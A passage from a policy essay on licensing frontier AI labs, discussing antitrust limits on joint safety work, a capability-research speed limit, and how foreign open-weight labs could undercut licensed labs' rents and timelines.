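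Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but many would welcome official guidance. Several experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

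The labs can probably do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give them some protection for this work. Gan notes that, under a federal law on cooperative research, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint projects and technical standards against the harm to competition. Sharing a method for testing models therefore carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release them.

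A speed limit in a licence would avoid most of this difficulty, because each lab would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. Even the people suing the labs say they don't object to them asking for regulation. But three licensed labs that meet regularly about safety could also use the meetings to discuss prices. The regulator would need to attend and limit the agenda to matters such as tests and incidents.

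### Labs beyond the licence's reach

Chinese labs that publish downloadable models could undercut a licensed oligopoly without applying for a licence. Suppose a customer values a licensed lab's model at $100 a month. She values a free Chinese model at $70, and it costs her $10 a month to run. The free model leaves her $60 better off, so the licensed lab can charge at most $40. If the Chinese model improves until she values it at $90, the licensed lab can charge at most $20.

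If the licensed labs faced competition from outside, their rents would depend on how far ahead they were. Those rents would be another reward for speed, even if the cap was meant to give each lab a secure income whether or not it hurried.

A speed limit makes the problem worse if outsiders ignore it. Under the 10% limit on capability research, Gan's three labs take 28 months to do 18 months' work. If a foreign lab is eight months behind and keeps to the original pace, it finishes in month 26, two months before the licensed labs. The licensed labs would have lost their lead and most of their rents, and the world would still face the danger from the foreign lab rushing.

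Foreign labs might not keep up that pace, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. They also need enough chips. But Ferguson told Broadband Breakfast that the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling, and if it is, more outsiders will be able to try.

A government could forbid domestic companies to use unlicensed foreign models. That would protect the licensed labs' income and leave their customers worse off, but it would not slow training abroad. The licensed labs could slow down by about as much as their lead over foreign labs without falling behind. They could slow down further only if the foreign labs, or their governments, accepted a limit too.
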